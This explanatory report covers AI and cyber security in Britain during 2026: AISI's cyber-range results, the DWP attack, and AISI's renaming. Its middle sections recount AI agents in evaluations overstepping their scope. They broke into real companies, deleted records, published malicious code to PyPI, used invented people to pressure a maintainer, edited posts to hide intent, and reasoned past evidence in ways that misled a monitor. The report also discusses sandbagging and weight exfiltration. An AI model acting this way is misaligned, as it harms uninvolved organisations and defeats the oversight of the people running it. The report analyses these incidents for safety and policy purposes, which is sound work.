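The models succeeded by forming theories about how the protected services behaved, running experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. An attacker that can investigate an unfamiliar system is harder to keep out than a program that only tries known attacks, which a well-maintained network should withstand.

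### What the ranges leave out

The Zero Energy result has limits, most of which AISI points out. The range had automatic protection but no security staff or AI to respond to the intrusion. A real company might notice strange activity during the 15 hours of a typical attack and disconnect the machine. AISI also had to turn off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well on simulated computers. The software lacked fixes released from September 2026 onwards.

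AISI had also misconfigured the network's router. The mistake let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected computers without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. Their success is therefore weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. But real companies make configuration mistakes too, and the models had to find this one and work out how to use it.

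Other differences may have made the test harder than reality. Zero Energy had no employees to trick, and none of the forgotten old equipment that gives attackers an easy way into many companies. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. It is unclear whether adding them would help or hinder a model. AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results.

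AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for these tests, so a member of the public could not just ask for the same attack. The safeguards are an obstacle, but in 2025 AISI found ways to get round those of every model it tested. The price is also far too low to deter a criminal. Keeping these abilities from criminals depends on developers restricting access to them, and those restrictions may not last once other companies release equally capable models.

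The tests do not measure uplift, because AISI did not compare human attackers who had a model with similar attackers who had none. A team of experts might have broken into Zero Energy without the model. But a novice with unrestricted access to GPT-6.2 Astra would presumably have gained a great deal, since the model needed no guidance beyond the goal.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. The NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, argues that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. The argument is reasonable despite the limits of the test, because many organisations have weaker networks than Zero Energy and would need years to replace their old systems, while within a few releases the models went from failing on this range to solving it every time.

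### The Five Eyes warning

Official warnings had become more urgent even before these results. On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint statement to business leaders (NCSC, *The AI shift in cyber risk*). According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), they warned that advanced AI was likely to increase the risk to businesses and governments within months. Attackers were already using it to find and exploit weaknesses, especially in old systems that their makers no longer support.

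The statement carries weight because agencies in five countries agreed on it. But these agencies share much of their intelligence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be. The statement is also a general judgement and does not show how many attacks AI had made possible.

The agencies told organisations to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install security fixes faster, replace unsupported equipment, limit who can reach critical systems, and practise their response to a break-in. This advice would have been sensible ten years earlier, which fits the NCSC's view that AI mostly speeds up familiar attacks. If AI regularly produced entirely new attacks, installing known fixes would be much less useful.

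### More reports in November

In November 2026 the NCSC said it was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. It received more reports of them that month than in the previous six months combined, according to Woollacott.

This is hard to interpret without the actual numbers. Seven reports in November would fit the description if there had been one in each of the previous six months. The count also depends on what victims notice and choose to report. On 3 November the NCSC had published its annual review, with prominent warnings about AI, and some organisations may have started looking for signs of AI that they would previously have ignored.

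A victim often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. The connections and commands the victim sees may look the same whether a person typed them, an ordinary program sent them or a model chose them. If an attacker used a model only to write a phishing email, there may be no trace of the model. The reports could therefore miss many attacks that involved AI and include some that did not. A real increase is still the most likely explanation, given how quickly the models were improving, but the sixfold figure is not a reliable measure of its size.

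### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The most prominent case so far is the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. The department took its online services down as a precaution on 26 November 2026. Two days later, ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026) reported that the department had confirmed a deliberate attack. Payments continued, but the online services were still down on 1 December.

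The government has been less consistent about the role of AI. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated an attack "enabled using AI tools", and later in the same answer said the government was "confirming" this. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Burnham's office was more cautious the same day, saying that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" it. McFadden, by then the work and pensions secretary, told the Commons that his department believed AI tools had enabled the attack.

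So the government has established that the attack was deliberate, but publicly the role of AI remains a well-informed suspicion. Speed suggests AI was involved, because an AI agent can try many things without resting. But attackers have long used ordinary programs that also work much faster than people, so speed is not conclusive. Investigators may have better evidence that they cannot publish, such as traces of instructions to a model.

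The government has not said whether a model carried out the attack or helped human hackers do it. It has not named a suspect or identified the agency that judged AI to be involved, so it would be wrong to attribute that judgement to GCHQ. The department said there was so far no evidence that anyone had taken customers' data, though some of the affected systems held personal information. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause.

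Even a firm finding that the attackers used AI would not show how much it helped them. If they used a model to write a few emails, they might have succeeded without it, but if a model found the way in and moved through the network by itself, the attack would be much closer to what AISI saw in Zero Energy. Martin notes that the government admitted in January that its approach to its own cyber security had failed. A department with old, poorly protected systems may be an easy target with or without AI.

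### Can defenders gain more than attackers?

Attackers use at most a few percent of the software flaws that researchers make public. Many flaws are hard to exploit or are in programs that hardly anyone uses. A model that finds thousands of new flaws will therefore not cause thousands of new kinds of attack.

The share of known flaws that attackers use could rise, however, depending on why it is low. If attackers ignore most flaws because exploiting them takes too much skilled work, cheap AI could make many more worth using. More flaws will make less difference if attackers already get all the victims they can handle from a few reliable methods. The annual review gives some support to this second explanation, since so many attacks still begin in the same few ways. But even if the share stays the same, doubling the number of known flaws would double the number that attackers use.

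Defenders can use the same models, as the government did in its pilots. In January 2024 the NCSC said that using AI to improve detection and make designs safer would offset AI's effect on the threat, but that more work was needed to understand by how much. Defenders have some advantages. A software company can give a model its full source code, let it search openly for as long as necessary, and fix a flaw for every customer before anyone else knows about it.

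But finding a flaw doesn't protect a system until its owner installs the fix, and an attacker needs only one system without it. AI can help both sides find flaws much faster, but a hospital may still have to wait weeks before it can safely restart its computers. Faster searching could therefore help attackers more in the short term, even if software becomes much safer in the long term.

By May 2025 the NCSC was more worried about who would benefit from AI. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and was almost certain that a divide would open between systems that kept up with the threat and a large number that did not. For example, a bank can pay for a frontier model to check its software every night, while a dental practice depends on the company that made its booking website and on someone remembering to install the update.

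## When an AI agent breaks into a system by itself, is that a safety or a security failure?

In 2026, AI models broke into real companies that nobody had chosen to attack. Most of these break-ins happened during tests of the models' hacking skills, and the developers have drawn different conclusions about what went wrong.

### Four break-ins by Claude

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered an outside organisation's real systems. Four of the six runs attacked the same company, so there were three victims. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed.

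The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, had built the exercises. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access but did not limit where it could search. In fact, a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and neither company had noticed.

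In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company and attacked that instead. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data and deleted some records. In another exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

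Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. As part of its attack on a fictional company, it published malicious code in PyPI, a public library of Python software. It spent hundreds of steps trying to open an account there, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the code within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies checking new software for malware. One of these systems leaked its access credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter its owner's live database.

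By the time Anthropic published its first account, it had reached two of the three victims. Neither had noticed the intrusion.

### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic first judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude had some reason to treat the real systems it found as part of the simulation.

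In September, after experimenting with the records, Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was misaligned in two ways. Claude's reasoning was biased, because it explained away evidence that the internet was real. Claude was also reckless, because it kept trying to finish the task even when this could do harm.

In one experiment, Anthropic showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during its run separately to other copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly described the evidence as real only about 1% of the time. So the model could recognise a real system, but rarely did so during the task.

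In another experiment, Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious code, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued to act outside the test about 45% of the time. If a mistaken belief had been the whole problem, correcting it should have reduced the harmful actions. Only a blunt statement that it had reached the public internet stopped the model from publishing the code by its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

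These experiments have weaknesses. Each replay began partway through a run, so the model may have been continuing an existing pattern, and Anthropic relied heavily on other AI models to grade the results. Its researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. But the conclusion is more credible because it was unwelcome to the company, which also admitted that its first account relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs.

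In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The simulation software actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures do not show how often such actions would occur in ordinary use.

### Irregular's other customers

The problems with Irregular's tests also affected other developers. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta said one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service, and that Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. WUWM (2026), an American public radio station, reported that Meta would not give more details. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website that shared a name with a fictional target.

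Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May 2026. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in one case the model guessed passwords until one worked, and in the others it used credentials it had found in public. Each time, it stopped once it determined that the company was real. Google said the break-ins did no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

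Google may be right, but stopping is weaker evidence of good alignment than it seems. Anthropic's research model also stopped by itself, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic replayed the run. Gemini stopped in all three known cases, which is encouraging, but three is a small number. Google's case would be more convincing if it also replayed its runs.

### The incident at AISI

AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, except that it had left the internet connection open on purpose so that the models would have the resources of a real attacker, including the ability to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on its cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

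Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

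This behaviour went further than Anthropic's own four incidents, in which the company had found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the runs further. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the assessment's findings included "severe overreach and dishonesty".

AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped the runs within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI declared a security incident and began to analyse it as both a cyber security and an alignment issue.

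Some of the causes were mistakes in the test. AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet. In some runs, faulty instructions also implied that the task was impossible without going beyond its scope. But the agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had correct instructions. According to OpenAI, the task named the networks they could attack and listed some systems as off limits. They therefore had clearer boundaries than Claude did in Irregular's tests.

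XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models detect that they are being tested. If the models are reacting to the test, they may behave worse in ordinary use.

### One break-in, three descriptions

The company that shared its name with a fictional target suffered an intrusion. Its staff have to fix the vulnerability, change the stolen credentials and restore the deleted records. They may also have to tell customers that an outsider has seen their data. They would have to do this whether the intruder was a criminal, a bored teenager or a misaligned model.

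Anthropic treated the same event as a failure of test design and of alignment. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the name matched and the network connection worked. It almost never checked this assumption. When Anthropic replayed the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Closing the internet connection would have prevented the break-in, but the model would still have tended to assume it had permission.

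A prosecutor might find that no human had intended the break-in. Computer crime offences usually require a person who meant to gain access and knew that it was unauthorised. The testers had told Claude to attack a company they had invented. In a letter to Meta about its incident, the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described the various companies' models as acting "without specific tasking direction". This is only partly right, because although nobody directed the models at real companies, people did tell them to break into something, with the usual safeguards reduced. A prosecutor might therefore ask whether someone had ignored an obvious risk, where the law makes that an offence.

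### Which definition copes with this?

Lin and colleagues' definition, based on intent, is useful for the developer because it makes the break-in a safety problem, so Anthropic should look at how it trained and tested the model. But the definition fails for the victim. It implies that when an outsider copies a company's database, the company has no security problem unless an adversary was involved.

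Treating the model itself as the adversary, on the grounds that it looked for weaknesses and adapted when an attempt failed, would require the victim to know what the model intended before saying whether its own security had failed. Anthropic's researchers could not always agree on such questions, even though they could replay the run and inspect the model's internal activity, which the victim could not do.

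Singhal defines security as the enforcement of a policy. This definition applies better to the victim's side of the incident, because the company had certainly not authorised Claude to enter its database. It is less useful for judging the test, because the instructions set no limits on where Claude could search, so there was no clear rule for it to break.

Zhao's definition, borrowed from Bloomfield and Rushby, fits this case best because it depends on the direction of the harm. Claude harmed something in its environment, so the break-in was a safety failure for Claude. It was also a security failure for the company's database, because something in the database's environment harmed it. Neither classification requires knowing the model's motives. Qi and colleagues give a similar account but tie security to malicious outsiders, which brings back the problem of intent.

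If AI security means only the protection of AI systems, most of these incidents were AI safety failures that caused ordinary cyber security failures at other organisations, not AI security failures. The attack on Hugging Face was also an AI security failure, because Hugging Face hosts AI models and data.

### The case for treating an agent as an insider

Many security specialists want to treat AI agents much as a bank treats its clerks. The bank limits which accounts each clerk can open, records what the clerk does and requires a second person to approve large payments. It doesn't need to know which clerks are dishonest, and the same measures catch honest mistakes.

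Gekker and colleagues count agents that act against their own host systems as an AI security problem. The experts they consulted ranked a permissions framework for agents third in importance, and research on how AI systems might attack their host computers fifth in cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which built the exercises that went wrong.

The main advantage of this approach is that it works whatever causes the agent's behaviour. An agent might send out a customer database because an attacker has hijacked it, because it has misunderstood its instructions or because it is pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. If it cannot open the database or connect to the outside world, it cannot send out the data in any of these cases.

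The 2026 incidents support the argument. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as planned. AISI's staff raised the alarm because of unusual network traffic, without having to work out what the agent was trying to do.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the controls the company now expects outside testers to use. Tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should check the isolation before each one. A monitor should follow the agent's actions as they happen and end the test if the agent goes out of bounds. Testers should also give the agent instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than statements about its access, such as "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if someone has set up the connection wrongly.

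But instructions are not a substitute for isolation. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder to stay within the task was the last thing it had received, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

### What controls cannot do

Anthropic points out that containment and monitoring do not address why its models took dangerous actions. If a model is willing to do harm to finish a task, everyone who uses it has to get these controls right, and someone will eventually make a mistake.

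A developer can train a model differently, whereas a bank can do little to change a dishonest clerk's character, so the comparison with a clerk stops being useful here. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and gave it more exercises in respecting limits. Some such exercises set an impossible task and reward the model for accepting failure. The retrained copy averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now says it was a mistake to leave early versions of the exercises out of the released model's training, which it did partly because its employees found the version without them easier to use.

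Monitoring can also fail. An Anthropic monitor that reviews records after the event flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. The model's written reasoning described the environment as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was knowingly misleading anyone. A more capable model that tried to deceive a monitor might be much harder to catch.

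Isolation also becomes less reliable as models improve. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. A barrier that held earlier models may therefore not hold more capable ones. Complete isolation would also make many agents useless.

An investigation that treated the agent only as an intruder would therefore end too early. In an ordinary break-in, investigators ask how the intruder got in and what they took. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that when the intruder is an AI agent, investigators should also ask whether particular rounds of training reinforced the behaviour, whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedy addresses the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, while the victim needs help the same day.

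### Planning for incidents in Britain

In October 2026, the government announced that the NCSC and AISI were working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It said this would require new expertise and capabilities, according to the Cabinet Office. The government is also considering how to identify and report near misses, and whether to cover loss of control in a cyber security bill.

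Responding to these incidents takes skill in both removing intruders and examining models. AISI needed both skills in its own incident, when its security staff raised the alarm and its researchers then read the agents' records.

The Cabinet Office's warning that such an incident could spread unusually fast and wide is plausible, because agents can be multiplied much faster than a criminal gang could recruit and organise people. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned channel over a single week, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat throughout the test they were taking. The full report (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the channel as a message board on which the agents coordinated an attack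 lasting several days.

Agents from different companies can also build on one another's work. At AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public. Copies of a model also share the same weights, so a situation that leads one copy to misbehave may lead thousands of others to do the same at once, which seldom happens with human employees.

If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can shut down every copy, which would give responders an advantage they lack against human hackers. But a shutdown would also cut off any hospitals and businesses that rely on the model, so the government should decide in advance who can ask for one and on what evidence. A shutdown would not work for a model whose weights are public.

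The plan also has to cover unreleased models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. This advice is sensible but would not have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, which happened in the kind of tests the company runs before a release.

Near-miss reporting could help, because a harmless incident may have the same cause as a harmful one. Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July, but the Gemini break-ins became public only in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported them. According to a report quoted by Willison (2026), Google had not thought they warranted disclosure, because the model did no harm and stopped once it recognised a real company. Yet the same faults in Irregular's tests had led to a theft of data elsewhere. A reporting rule would still depend on companies looking for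 incidents, and Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August.

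## Why did the UK rename its AI Safety Institute, and did the work change?

The AI Security Institute, which now helps to plan for incidents with AI agents, was called the AI Safety Institute for 15 months. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He presented it as a better description of what the institute's staff already did, but critics thought the government was giving up part of that work.

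### From taskforce to institute

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, for which the government announced £100 million in April 2023. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce and now chairs AISI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, traces the institute to a meeting that year with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, he announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute.

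Intelligence officials had a role from the beginning. The taskforce's advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, alongside AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. By May 2024 the institute had tested leading models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities and how well their safeguards worked, according to its own archived posts. It was therefore already studying the risks of weapons and cyber attacks when Kyle spoke nine months later.

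### What Kyle announced in Munich

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. Its scientists were studying whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber attacks, and how it could undermine human control. They were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias.

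Kyle also announced a criminal misuse team, which would study AI's role in crime with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing, and look for ways to stop abusers making sexual images of children. The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, on scientific abilities that could serve both medicine and weapons, and would build on the NCSC's expertise in hacking. He also told the institute to test models from any country, including those whose developers publish the weights, and to share the results with allies rather than the public.

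Ten days later he explained the decision to Parliament, and his explanations do not quite match. In a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, he said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". In a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the institute "will not focus on" bias or freedom of speech, which his department would handle elsewhere. The founding paper had given bias as an example of the harms to society that the institute would test for, so on that subject Kyle was narrowing the institute's job.

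Most of the dangers Kyle listed are misuse by this report's definitions. A terrorist who gets weapon-making advice from a chatbot is misusing it, but has attacked it only if he had to break its safeguards first. Kyle used "security" to mean the security of the country and its people, not the protection of AI systems, which remained mainly the NCSC's job.

He still raised AI safety concerns, though the new name didn't reflect them. He told the conference that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. He repeated the first point in his statement and his letter.

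The timing suggests Kyle also had a political reason. Three days earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had said he was not there to talk about AI safety, and both the United States and the UK had declined to sign the summit's declaration. In Munich, Kyle praised American companies for taking security risks seriously and promised that the institute's tests were not a barrier to market access. If the UK government wanted to keep its access to American models, it had good reason to choose a word the American government preferred. But this evidence is circumstantial, and Kyle never gave this as a reason. The American institute dropped "safety" from its own name a few months later.

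### The objections and Hogarth's reply

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how AI affects people and society, objected that the government had explicitly removed bias from the renamed institute's work, and feared that a range of harms would go unaddressed. For example, a benefits office might use a model that wrongly flags disabled claimants as likely fraudsters. No terrorist or hacker is involved, and no single error is a catastrophe, so a body that studies only the gravest threats to national security would probably never look at it.

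Kyle answered that his department dealt with bias in other ways. His main example was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for projects to reduce discrimination by AI. The government had launched it in October 2023 with up to £400,000, about 0.6% of what AISI now spends in a year. He also mentioned the department's work on AI assurance, ways of checking that AI systems are trustworthy. The government has since decided to break up that department, so his promise now depends on whoever inherited its work, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's objection remains sound.

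*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper by researchers at the American AI Now Institute, objects on more technical grounds to broad tests of a model's abilities. The objection applies to AISI under either name. AISI can find that a model knows a great deal about chemistry, but an army can't tell from that whether to trust the model with its maps.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned for laws against catastrophic AI risks, also criticised the renaming. People concerned about those risks feared that "security" would turn attention towards hostile states and criminals, leaving nobody to address models that go wrong without being misused.

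Hogarth replied that the institute had focused on security from the start. The taskforce's advisory board and the May 2024 tests are evidence for his claim. But security had never been the institute's only focus, and his reply did not answer the objection about bias.

### What the institute dropped, kept and added

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, written after the renaming, is the best evidence of its later work. Comparing it with the founding paper and the May 2024 tests can help show whether the work changed.

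| Subject | Before February 2025 | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tested | Continued, mostly in private |
| Cyber attacks | Tested | Continued and grew |
| Getting round safeguards | Tested | Continued |
| Loss of control | In the founding paper, with tests of agents | Continued and grew |
| Manipulation of people | In the founding paper | Continued as "human influence" |
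| Fraud and other crime | No separate team | New team |
| Wider effects on society | Grants for outside research | New in-house programme |
| Bias | In the founding paper | Dropped as a priority |

The criminal misuse team did the work Kyle had promised. AISI and other parts of government wrote a set of requests for help with crime, some openly harmful and some that might have an innocent purpose. One asked how to embezzle money without a company's auditors noticing. The researchers reworded the requests many times, put them to several models, and had another model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The agenda lists the weaknesses of this test, which used only text and gave each model only one chance to answer. The test also measured whether a model would comply, not whether its advice would help a real embezzler. AISI planned to study that separately, by comparing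 people who had a model with people who had only an internet search.

Work on loss of control also expanded, which is the strongest evidence against the fear that safety work would disappear. AISI built 50 tasks to test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to get a model's weights out of a computer while doing a legitimate job, without another model detecting it. The agenda also covers *sandbagging* at length, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. This matters to every other subject in the table because, for example, a model that sandbagged on biology questions would wrongly appear unable to help make a biological weapon.

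Some of the research has little to do with security in any ordinary sense. AISI studies whether people form one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and whether asking chatbots about health or relationships leaves people better or worse off. In 2025 it began a programme on "societal resilience", covering subjects such as overreliance on AI and changes in the labour market. It also published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, which it still featured on its homepage in October 2026. According to The Star, the institute found that chatbots could swing people's political opinions. Kyle had said the scientists were not looking into freedom of speech, and strictly speaking they were not, but research on persuasion is much closer to politics than his speech implied.

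Other publications are hard to classify as either security or safety work. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) described testing an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a closed environment on its research platform. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A security specialist would see this as a leak of confidential information, while a safety researcher would worry more that a model that can work out where it is may also work out that it is being tested.

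The ties with the NCSC produced visible results, including the proposals described earlier for reporting broken safeguards and joint work on how defenders can use advanced AI. Outsiders cannot judge the defence work in the same way, because AISI leaves its research on dangerous science out of the agenda.

Grants followed a similar pattern. In May 2024 the government announced up to £8.5 million for outside research on "systemic" safety, which means protecting society from AI's wider effects, such as deepfakes or failures in public services. In July 2025, after the renaming, AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that began with £15 million for research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. Almost any definition of AI safety includes this work. The new fund was nearly twice as large as the earlier one, although other governments, companies and charities contributed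 to it.

AISI's staff also grew, from just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 to more than a hundred technical staff by October 2026. The team was already growing quickly before the name changed, and every government since 2023 has supported it, so the growth should not be credited to the new name. The Star puts AISI's total government backing at £360 million. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement does not give AISI's share.

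The AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its work before and after the name change as one programme. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's first public review of its results, covers tests since November 2023 on subjects important to "national security and public safety". An institute has an obvious interest in presenting its history as consistent, but the record mostly supports this view. AISI clearly lost its work on bias, but almost all its other work continued or grew, including the safety research that the new name seemed to leave out.

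### Is an institute without powers enough?

Kyle meant to reassure when he promised in Munich that the tests would not stand in any company's way. By the autumn of 2026, the main complaint about AISI was that its tests did not stand in companies' way, and this had little to do with the institute's name.

The institute's loss of access to American models that September made the problem public. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Burnham faced questions in the Commons after the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Separately, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited until September for confirmation.

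In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose and described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. The same month, the government proposed a legal clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

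There is a good case for leaving AISI as it is. Its testers depend on companies' goodwill, and a company may speak more freely to a scientist than to an inspector who can fine it. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, told The Star that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and report back. His team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. In April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing.

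But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a developer disagree about a model's safety. If AISI found that a model could help a novice make a nerve agent, and the developer disagreed, AISI could not stop the release. The lack of a legal power to obtain models was one of ten gaps the committee found in the UK's arrangements.

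The committee also wants to protect the cooperation AISI already gets from companies. This can be compatible with enforcement, because the body that tests a model does not have to enforce the rules. The NCSC, for example, advises companies but does not regulate them. AISI could remain a scientific adviser while a minister or regulator held the power to demand a model for testing. Companies would probably become more guarded if AISI's findings could lead to a ban, but they already have reasons to be guarded, and cooperation failed in September without any such power in place.

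The government had seemed to accept part of this argument long before. According to the campaign group ControlAI, it had promised in its response to an AI plan for the economy to make AISI a statutory body, meaning one established by law. Even then, AISI could demand a model only if the law gave it that power.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

The AI Security Institute's two directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 about AI that helps to build better AI, and he asked them to publish the letter the next day. The institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, calls the growing use of AI agents in this work "AI R&D automation". If the process no longer needed people, it would be *recursive self-improvement*, in which a more capable model does more research, the research produces a more capable model, and so on.

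The directors wrote that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reports. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

This is a safety concern in the sense used throughout this report, because it involves no hacker, thief or terrorist and would remain even if every company guarded its models perfectly. It also affects security. The primer notes that faster progress could bring forward AI's ability to help with cyber attacks and biological weapons, before anyone has had time to measure these abilities or develop protections.

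ai-monitor's unsigned German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) summarises the letter's evidence. Several of the figures come from AI companies measuring their own work using their own methods. OpenAI says each of its researchers now directs nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day they work themselves, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic says AI leads 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. METR estimates from internal company data that, as a result, models are improving about twice as fast as before.

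These figures need careful handling. Suppose models did 26% of a company's research instantly, while people did the rest at their old speed. The work would take 74% as long, so research would be

1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35

times as fast. That is well short of double. METR's estimate could still be right, because AI also helps people with the work they lead, and agents can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. But the share of work that AI leads says little by itself about how fast models are improving.

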